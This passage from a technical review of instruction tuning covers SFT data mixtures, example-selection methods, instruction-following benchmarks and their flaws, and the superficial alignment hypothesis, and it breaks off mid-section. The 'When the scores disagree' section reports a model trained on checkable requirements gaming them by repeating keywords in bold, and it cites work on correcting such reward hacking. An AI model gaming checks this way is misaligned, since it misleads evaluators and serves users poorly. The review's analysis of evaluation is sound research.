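Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained a separate copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve datasets, and another on a mixture of seven of them. They used six tests, but the table leaves out one, a set of hard reasoning tasks. ShareGPT consists of conversations that users had with chatbots and then shared.

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Knowledge | School maths | Questions in 11 languages | Code | AlpacaEval |
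|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Flan V2 | Existing datasets | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT | Existing datasets, with human reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Dolly | People | 45.6 | 18.0 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| OpenAssistant | People | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
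| Alpaca | Later OpenAI model | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven | People and OpenAI models | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Each dataset mostly helped with what it contained. Training on written reasoning raised the mathematics score from 14.5 to 40.0. Flan V2, whose answers average less than a tenth the length of ShareGPT's, was best for knowledge but nearly useless for open-ended requests. Six of the twelve datasets lowered the mathematics score and eight lowered the multilingual one. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to forgetting, since most of the datasets contain little worked reasoning and few languages other than English. Self-Instruct lowered all five scores that could be compared with the base model's, probably because an untuned GPT-3 had written its answers.

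The mixture had the highest average score but came first on only two of the six tests. The base model mattered about as much as the training data. After training on the same mixture, four base models of roughly 7 billion parameters had average scores from 22.2 to 45.7.

### A thousand runs

Those results came mainly from one family of base models. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned twelve base models of about 7 billion parameters each, producing 1,070 models. They used ten English datasets and usually took 1,000 examples from each to remove differences in dataset size. They report results mainly for ten of the base models.

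Training on Alpaca or the chat dataset UltraChat improved most scores. FLAN lowered most of them, except on a question-answering test similar to its own data. LIMA did no better than Alpaca or UltraChat, although its examples were carefully selected. Scores on tests of similar skills rose and fell together in every model, but two datasets could complement each other in one base model and conflict in another. A mixture tuned for one model may therefore not suit another.

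Perplexity under the base model was the best predictor of improvement, ahead of length and topic similarity, and datasets with lower perplexity led to larger gains. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss per token, so the answer "Blue." in the earlier worked example, with a mean loss of 0.803, has a perplexity of about 2.2. Harada and colleagues conclude that SFT works best on text to which the base model already assigns fairly high probability. With only ten datasets, though, it is hard to separate the effect of perplexity from that of other differences between the datasets. Very short answers tend to have high perplexity, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between FLAN's brief answers and chat data.

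The study also found that training changed the weights most in the upper layers, but the size of the change about 60% of the way through the network correlated most closely with improvement. English training data raised scores on Chinese and Japanese versions of a knowledge test as well. In three base models, 20,000 examples gave no consistent advantage over 1,000.

### A current mixture

Developers of reasoning models still use far more data than that. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think contains 2,268,468 examples. About 42% are mathematics and science, 30% code, and 20% chat and instructions with precise requirements, such as a word limit. Safety and multilingual data make up about 4% each. Most of the answers, with their chains of thought, came from two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

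Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and trained a separate model on these plus up to 100,000 examples from each dataset they considered adding. The model trained on the starting set alone averaged 39.2 across nine tests. Adding instructions with precise requirements raised the average to 45.9 and nearly doubled the score on a test of such instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered one coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding SYNTHETIC-2, a set of verified reasoning examples, helped most, raising the average to 47.3.

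Some of these gains may come from quantity, since each addition could double the amount of training data. In two other runs, the researchers replaced the starting set's code examples instead of adding to them, and the average fell to 34.5 and 36.9. They still put both replacement datasets in the final mixture because their rule was to include at least part of any dataset that helped on at least one test. One had lowered both coding scores and clearly helped only on a graduate-level science test, by two points.

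*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model whose developers kept 1.31 million of 2.27 million candidate reasoning examples after checking their structure, answers and reasoning. They found that too large a share of long reasoning made the model worse at following instructions, so they adjusted the proportions over several rounds. For *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), developers set each subject's share of the data in proportion to how much that subject had raised benchmark scores. The model trained on the resulting 150,000 examples averaged 60.99, about six points above the starting model and higher than models trained on two mixtures based on the meaning of the texts. The comparison favoured this mixture because its proportions were already based on benchmark scores.

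### How selection methods score examples

After choosing a mixture of sources, developers still have to decide which examples to take from each one. Many methods score every candidate, usually for quality, difficulty or likely influence.

The simplest way to measure quality is to ask a model for a grade. SelectIT has the model rate each example from 1 to 5, using several wordings of the question, and trusts ratings that are confident and consistent. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) uses the loss instead:

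IFD = (mean loss on the answer, given the instruction) / (mean loss on the answer alone)

If the loss is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.5 with it, IFD is 0.75. The method selects examples with high values, on the theory that the model still has something to learn when the instruction doesn't help it much. A high value can also mean that the answer has little to do with the instruction.

Influence methods estimate how training on an example would affect the model. LESS starts with a few examples of the developer's target task and compares their gradients with those of each candidate example. If two gradients point in a similar direction, a training step on the candidate should also lower the loss on the target task. Diversity methods instead select for variety across the whole set. They may group the examples into clusters and draw from each, or repeatedly add the example least like those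 already chosen.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, start from in-context learning, the ability that makes few-shot prompting work. They reason that a good example in a prompt should also be good to train on. For each candidate, they find similar instructions, sort these into clusters, and take the most complex one from each cluster as a probe. They then measure how far IFD on each probe falls when the candidate appears in the prompt as a solved example:

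score = average over probes of ½ · (1 − similarity) · (IFD without the candidate − IFD with it)

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the candidate and the probe. If a candidate lowers a probe's IFD from 0.8 to 0.6 and their similarity is 0.6, that probe contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The weighting gives candidates higher scores for helping with less similar instructions. The method then takes the highest-scoring candidates in order and skips any that are too much like one already chosen.

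Llama 3.1 8B performed better when trained on the 10% of a GPT-4-written Alpaca dataset that this method selected than when trained on all of it. The judge preferred the model trained on the subset more often than the other, by a margin of 21.5% of the test instructions. IFD selection did nearly as well, with a margin of 19.8%, and slightly better than the new method on the WizardLM data.

Han and Huang write in their abstract that difficulty correlates negatively with influence, but the correlations they report are positive, at 0.39 and 0.26. Even so, the top 10% of examples by difficulty and the top 10% by influence overlapped by only 10% on one dataset and 14% on the other, and chance alone would produce a 10% overlap. The hardest examples were little more likely than others to be the most helpful. The main comparisons also don't include a random 10% of the examples, so they don't show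 whether the score caused the improvement or whether any smaller set would have done as well.

### Does selection beat a random sample?

Selection methods often don't beat random sampling when the pool is large. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) used six methods to choose 10,000 examples from each of two pools, one with about a million examples and the other with more than 440,000. They compared the results with five random samples of the same size, using two base models. Of the 24 resulting models, five had a higher average than the best random run, each by less than one point. About four would be expected to do so if the methods were no better than chance. Ten had a lower average than the worst random run.

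Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. That test is weak evidence because it pools scores from different benchmarks, and scores vary much more between benchmarks than between methods. The spread of the random runs is more informative. In one setting, their averages ranged from 57.0 to 59.3, so a method compared with a single random sample can look two points better or worse by chance. *Chasing Random* (2024) similarly reports that selection methods do well in some setups but may do worse than random sampling in others.

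Methods that score each example separately often fail to beat random selection, probably because they choose examples that are similar to one another. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five measures of difficulty on three question-answering datasets. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. The researchers also divided each dataset into clusters and measured how much the selected examples' distribution across clusters differed from the full dataset's. Random samples always differed least. Accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was larger, with correlations across methods ranging from −0.71 to −0.90.

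They also tested the explanation directly by dividing the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one example from each. On the three single-task datasets, this did about as well as random selection, as expected if random samples already cover the data well. On a much more varied general mixture, it beat every other method when they selected a small share of the data. Xia and colleagues found something similar when they applied selection methods within clusters. This raised the average score of the cross-entropy method, which selects examples with a high loss, by about five points on Llama 3 8B and three on Qwen2-7B, but the other methods gained less or scored lower than before.

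Selecting examples by length is an alternative that takes little compute. When Xia and colleagues selected by length within clusters, Llama 3 8B did better than with any random sample from either pool, but Qwen2-7B's results fell within the range of its random samples. In the ablations for *NebulaExp-8B*, length also came well ahead of loss, IFD and entropy for choosing mathematics examples.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the best large-scale result for selection in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They chose 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and averaged the scores on seven tests. Most methods did worse than a random sample balanced across sources, which scored 47.5. Choosing the examples with the highest loss scored 36.6, which fits Harada and colleagues' finding about perplexity. A method called RDS+ scored 50.9, about the same as training on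 the whole pool. It compares the model's internal representation of each candidate with those of a few sample questions and takes the closest matches for each question in turn.

RDS+ had an advantage over random selection because its sample questions resembled the tests. When the researchers used real user prompts instead, the average fell to 47.8, barely above random. Using prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, gave 50.4 on this pool. On a second pool, with a newer base model, the same prompts gave 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. The chat score rose by 12 points, but the model became much worse at answering questions about a passage and questions in other languages. RDS+ is therefore good at finding data for a stated purpose, but if a developer states the purpose too narrowly, the model may lose other abilities.

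The second pool, which held the raw data behind the Allen Institute for AI's open model Tülu 3, also allowed a comparison between random selection and human judgement. Random samples from the pool averaged 74.6 and 74.7 on the seven tests, while the developers' official mixture, with the same number of examples, averaged 73.3. However, the tests did not cover safety, and developers include some data for that purpose.

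Targeted selection seems to matter most when the training set is small. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found that no method was best in every case. Gradient-based methods often had the best average results for small training sets, but their advantage shrank as the sets grew. The comparison also depends on how much compute selection takes. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ justified the compute used to score the pool only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. They didn't have enough compute to run LESS on the full pool.

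Selection also helps more when the pool contains many bad examples. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports gains of about 1% to 3% over the best competing method, where the competitors included random selection. The largest gains over using all the data came from noisier pools. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) gives a clearer case. After training on a random sample of coding agents' work records, a model fixed 46.2% of software bugs, slightly fewer than before training. Training on an equally large set, chosen by a model that predicted which attempts had succeeded, gave better results. Many real attempts fail, and a random sample includes those failures as examples to imitate.

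## How is instruction following measured, and where do the measures mislead?

Whether one training set looks better than another can depend on the test. In Han and Huang's comparison, a judge model rated training on a selected tenth of a dataset above training on the whole. But training on all the data gave the best results on IFEval, which checks whether answers meet exact requirements such as a word limit. In most tests of instruction following, either a program checks stated requirements or a judge, human or model, decides how good an answer is.

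### Requirements that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval because human ratings were slow and expensive, and ratings by a model were only as reliable as the model. The test has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, such as including a keyword, avoiding commas or writing entirely in capitals. The researchers attached one to three requirements to each request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and edited every prompt by hand.

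One prompt is a request for the builder, location and year of the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so the sample answer, which gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in about ten words, passes. An answer with the wrong name or no year would also pass. Hardly any sensible answer would reach 487 words, so the prompt tests very little.

Other prompts are harder to score fairly. Suppose a user asks for an email of fewer than 100 words that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". The model writes 80 words and ends with that line, but puts it in bold, which adds asterisks to the text. Under strict scoring, the email meets the word limit but fails on the ending because the characters don't match. It scores one out of two at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level, where every requirement has to be met.

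Loose scoring also tries the answer without asterisks, without its first line, without its last line, and with every combination of these changes. It counts a requirement as met if any of the eight versions meets it, so the email passes. Removing the first line is meant to deal with openings such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also bring an answer that was too long under the limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat loose accuracy as a supplement to strict accuracy. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring at the prompt level, and 83.6% and 85.4% at the instruction level. Two papers can therefore report "IFEval accuracy" for the same model and differ by more than eight points.

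### Answers that a judge compares

Most requests contain nothing that a short program can check, and knowledge tests are a poor substitute. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, could not effectively distinguish chat models from their base models, although users strongly preferred the chat models.

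MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A strong model, originally GPT-4, either grades one model's answers or picks the better of two. To compare its verdicts with human opinion, the team behind MT-Bench also set up Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

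AlpacaEval's win rate is the average probability, over 805 instructions, that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's. It depends heavily on the baseline, which has changed over time. Wang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter Alpaca model won 21.9% of comparisons with the older baseline, but the original 7-billion-parameter Alpaca won 2.6% against the newer baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The difference in model size can't explain most of that gap.

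Zheng and colleagues also measured several ways judges go wrong. They gave three judge models pairs of similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. When the verdict changed, it was usually because the judge chose whichever answer came first. One remedy is to ask once in each order and count a win only if both verdicts agree. GPT-4 also accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics problem in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve itself. When it had a reference solution, it did so in 3 of 20. The data did not show whether judges favour their own answers.

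To test for a preference for length, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

Longer answers usually add detail rather than just repetition, so GPT-4 may be a less safe judge than that result suggested. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted AlpacaEval's baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to answer either concisely or with as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers, and the detailed ones won 64.3%. A developer could therefore raise a model's win rate considerably just by training it to write more. Human raters can also mistake style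 for substance, as they did with early models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

### Correcting for length

Dubois and colleagues tried to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic( M + φ · tanh(D / s) + I )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. M is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline, and I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. D is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's decisions about this model. Because tanh levels off, extra words matter less once one answer is already much longer than the other.

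Setting D to zero in the fitted regression removes the length term, and the win rate is then recalculated. Suppose M is −0.5, the length term is 0.8 and I is zero. The uncorrected probability of winning is logistic(0.3), or about 57%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.5), or about 38%, so this model's win rate is above 50% only because its answers were longer.

The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The largest falls were among open models trained with preference-based RL, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

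Some of the bias remains. Changing the prompt from concise to detailed still moved the baseline's corrected win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%, and Claude 2.1's from 18.2% to 30.3%. Part of this may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can omit something useful. AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't correct for length because human raters showed a similar preference for longer answers. The regression also needs both short and long answers from each model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's answers are always long, the data shows little about how it would do with short ones, so the corrected win rate may be wrong.

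### Familiar and unfamiliar requirements

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on the test's 25 types of requirement. Developers can do this without using the test questions, by writing new prompts that ask for a certain number of bullet points or a final postscript, for example. The technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes generating training data from IFEval's list of requirements.

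The IFBench test combines 300 prompts from real conversations with 58 new types of requirement. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this gap to overfitting, but they also deliberately chose difficult requirements. Keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions would be harder than avoiding commas even for a model trained on neither. Their training experiments give better evidence. They used RL to train models on 29 further types of requirement plus between 5 and all 25 of IFEval's. Including all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number of IFEval types included made much less difference to IFBench scores. In another experiment, they changed only the numbers in the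 requirements, for instance training a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing it on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range consistently scored lower than models trained on the range used in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

IFBench scores have since risen sharply. Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. The scores don't follow general ability closely. Ai2 (2026), which made IFBench, reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on Artificial Analysis' general index, but Gemini scored 77.1% on IFBench and no leading Claude model scored above 58.6%. An Artificial Analysis employee quoted in the report says that developers put more training into coding and tool use, and that those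 gains rarely carry over to following precise instructions. Since IFBench and its training requirements are public, a high score in late 2026 is weaker evidence of generalisation than the same score would have been in mid-2025.

### Small changes to the prompt

A model can also pass a test prompt and fail a close variant of it. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first asked Qwen3-8B for responses of many lengths. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many test cases fail. They then expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten. Some variants reworded the request, some added a harmless extra requirement that the program didn't score, and others changed the original requirement or the task. A model got credit for a group only if it passed all ten.

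GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original IFEval and about 78% on the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%. The relative drop was 54.7% for an older version of GPT-3.5 and 61.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model. Rankings also changed, with Gemma 3 27B moving from 17th on the original test to 7th on the groups.

These drops overstate how much wording matters, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one even if the wording has no effect. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten about 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, presumably because its failures cluster on the same difficult requests. Two of the three kinds of variant also change what the user asks for. The results do show that passing one prompt is weak evidence that a model will reliably handle similar requests. The change in rankings is also informative, since every model faced the same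 stricter rule.

### Conversations, system prompts and expert criteria

IFEval's prompts are single messages. Real users add requirements as they go, and companies put standing instructions in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's first message. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests these situations with 1,645 expert-written conversations, each with up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for the last response. A judge model checks each criterion, and the response has to meet all of them. GPT-5 did best at 77.9%, scoring 86.9% on complex single requests but 73.9% when instructions carried over from earlier messages and 72.8% when they came from a system prompt. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. When He, Li and colleagues used criteria of this kind as the reward in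 RL, Llama 4 Maverick's score on their own test rose by 6.7 points, so developers can train for this format too.

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, tested four skills in longer conversations: keeping to an early instruction, using facts the user mentioned earlier, revising a text over several rounds, and staying consistent. If a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes, the judge sees only the final response and is asked only whether any recipe contains nuts. Scale Labs reports that judges given such questions agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% for judges given the whole conversation and no question.

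Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at the test's release, scoring 41.4%. In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel (2026) asked in *MultiChallenge Update* whether about 66 might be a soft ceiling. By October, Scale Labs listed GPT 6.1 Sol at 82.0, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7 and Muse Spark at 75.5. The order of these three is uncertain because their margins of error, between four and just over five points, overlap. The early score is not directly comparable with the later ones because Gupta and Siegel had replaced the judge and revised 54 tasks.

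*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test that spreads one to three IFBench requirements across conversations in which the user writes four to ten messages. Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.4% of conversations. The average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one requirement to 12.5% with three. Models met early requirements as often as recent ones, so the difficulty came from meeting several at once, not from forgetting. That may not hold for longer conversations, since accuracy fell over 50 turns in SEQUOR, another test the paper cites.

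A second part of ComplexIF uses a judge for requirements such as tone or audience. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average, although every judge ranked the models in nearly the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but it had also written the tasks, and the researchers had kept only tasks it could solve. Comparisons across the 14 models are also uneven because the proprietary models reasoned before answering and only one open model did. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the checkable requirements from 22.3% to 37.6%.

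### When the scores disagree

Pyatkin and colleagues tested several versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, so readers can see how each kind of training affects each measure. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
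| SFT, DPO and the standard RL stage | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| SFT, DPO and RL on checkable requirements | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The last version is clearly the best on IFEval and IFBench, but on AlpacaEval it is much worse than the version it started from. For example, when a prompt set a problem about the price of flowers and asked for at least 972 words, certain keywords and several highlighted sections, the model repeated the keywords in bold over and over. When GPT-4.1 rated answers against the prompts with the requirements removed, it gave higher ratings to the model as it was before this training. Even a trivial constraint can make a tuned model less helpful, but here the training rewarded the model for putting the constraint first.

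Adding a reward for general answer quality brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, but IFBench fell to 30. Later work suggests the trade-off need not be so severe. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compared answers to IFBench prompts from models trained with a method called CALIF against answers from models trained on checkable requirements alone. The CALIF models won 78.1% of the pairwise comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

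A rise in IFEval after SFT is good evidence that a model obeys those 25 types of requirement more often. If the training data contained the same types, only a test with unfamiliar ones can show whether the model has learned anything broader. A higher AlpacaEval win rate means that a particular judge chooses the model's answers over a particular baseline's more often than before. SFT can raise the win rate by changing the length and style of answers, so claims of added knowledge or reasoning ability need support from tests with known answers, such as MMLU or GSM8K. Those tests can fail to measure most of what users notice. In the table, DPO nearly triples the AlpacaEval win rate but adds less than three points on MMLU.

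Instruction following is also hard to measure before any instruction tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues left the starting scores of their base models blank because those models had no chat template. A newly tuned model's score therefore reflects both learning to respond in the expected format and learning to do what the prompt asks, and readers can't separate the two from the score alone.

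## Does instruction tuning teach new abilities, or mainly a way of answering?

Instruction tuning at least teaches a model to reply in the expected format. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that it teaches little else. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their term for post-training, teaches the model only which of the many formats it already knows to use with people. They reasoned that if the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model well.

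Researchers now use the name for three different claims. The first is that a few examples can turn a base model into a good assistant. The second is that a tuned model differs little from its base model, both in its weights and in the words it produces. The third is that a tuned model can do only what its base model could already do. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A telephone number is little data and takes up little memory, but a person who learns one still knows something new. Conversely, a developer might need a million examples to make a model reliably use a skill it already had.

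### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tuned the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 examples from Super-Natural Instructions. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The model, also called LIMA, had no preference training or reinforcement learning.

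Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as better or equally good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. In the other 57% of comparisons with GPT-4, they preferred GPT-4's answer. They tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, 44 met the prompt's requirements.

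In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, none of them dialogues, and 15 of its 42 replies failed in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, only one of 46 replies failed. A model can hardly learn to hold a conversation from 30 examples, so it must have had most of that ability already.

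LIMA supports the claim about data for general chat, but it provides little evidence about mathematics or code. Its main tests measured which open-ended answers people preferred, not whether the answers were correct. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the writers of these prompts had been in close contact with the writers of the training prompts.

### Training with parts of the instructions missing

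If instruction tuning mainly teaches a format, training examples should still work with much of their meaning removed. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* They tuned a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 on 756 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 others. They reduced the definitions of classification tasks to the permitted labels and deleted the definitions of other tasks. Training this way worked about as well as training with the original definitions.

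They also compared the tuned model with random guessing. After tuning on one example per task, the model gave a permitted label 97% of the time, up from 27%, and its accuracy on classification tasks rose from about 13% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random would have scored 42.6%, so nearly all of the gain could have come from learning which labels were permitted. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, so the additional data did teach the model more than that.

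The prompts in these experiments contained the same information twice, so the results don't show that models ignore instructions. The prompts with shortened definitions still included two correctly solved examples, from which the model could infer the task. The prompts with a wrong example kept the full definition, and the answers that the model trained on were still correct. Alpaca, which had trained on more varied requests, clearly did use the definitions. Its score on tasks that require written answers, measured by overlap with reference answers, fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when Kung and Peng shortened the definitions.

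In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the user's turn left empty, so the model never saw the instructions. In length-corrected AlpacaEval comparisons, it won 43.3% of the time against a copy trained on the full instruction-response pairs, while the base model won 2.4% of the time against the same copy. The results for an early Olmo model were almost the same.

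To explain this, the researchers tested whether base models can already match answers to questions. They gave a model an instruction and compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct response and to a response from another example. The Llama base model gave the correct response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. Base models therefore seem able to match answers to questions, but they give even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another question. Training on responses makes answers in general more likely, and the model's existing knowledge then makes the relevant one more likely than the others.

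Training on a single narrow task also worked to some extent. Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons after training only on school mathematics problems and 22.9% after training only on poems. When asked how the US states got their names, both models replied in ordinary prose. The mathematics model often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, as in its training data. Training on chess games failed because the model then answered almost every request with chess moves.

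Hewitt and colleagues even got some instruction following without any training. They multiplied the base model's next-token probabilities by those from a short set of handwritten rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. One rule makes the end marker more likely as the answer gets longer. Another penalises tokens that have already appeared. The third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens at every position. For instance, it makes "I" and "should" less likely, because base models often began mistaken refusals with them. The combined model won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

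A simple change can therefore get a model to answer, but not necessarily well. Hewitt and colleagues show three sample answers from the rule-based model and consider only one really good. Some pretraining data also contains instruction examples, which would make all these results less surprising. The developers of the early Olmo model did not deliberately include any, but ordinary web pages contain plenty of questions followed by answers.

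### Comparing a tuned model with its base

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models with their base models token by token. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model Llama-2-7B ranked its chat version's choice first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%.

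The remaining tokens, which the researchers called "shifted", were mostly words that structure an answer or introduce a warning, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot". The two models usually agreed on the words that carried factual content, and they differed most at the start of an answer.

Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the same change with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens of general guidance and three carefully styled examples before the user's request. OpenAI models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its official instruction-tuned version averaged 4.44. With the prompt, Llama-2-70B also scored slightly higher than its chat version (4.74 to 4.67), but Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower than its own (4.33 to 4.47). The open models were all weak at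 coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues accept that those tasks may still need tuning.

In the test behind the 77.7% figure, the base model continued the tuned model's text at every position rather than writing its own answers. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", both models may well continue in the same way, but the base model might never have started like that on its own.

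Counting shifted tokens also treats them all as equally important. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the others to change, and how, could be very complicated. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) describe a bakery problem that requires adding $204, $160 and $330. The tuned model correctly wrote $694, but the base model, given the same preceding text, preferred an 8 to the 6. Lin and colleagues' method counts this as one shifted token, even though it decides whether the answer is right.

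### LoRA, full fine-tuning and borrowed words

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, used the token comparison to study the effect of the training method. They tuned Llama 2 and other base models on open datasets, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and took three measurements at each position:

- **KL divergence** between the base model's and the tuned model's next-token probabilities.
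- **Base probability**, the probability that the base model gives to the token chosen by the tuned model.
- **Base rank**, the position of that token in the base model's ranking.

Suppose the tuned model writes "However" where the base model gives that word a probability of 0.03 and ranks it fifth. The word counts as a shifted token because it is outside the base model's top three.

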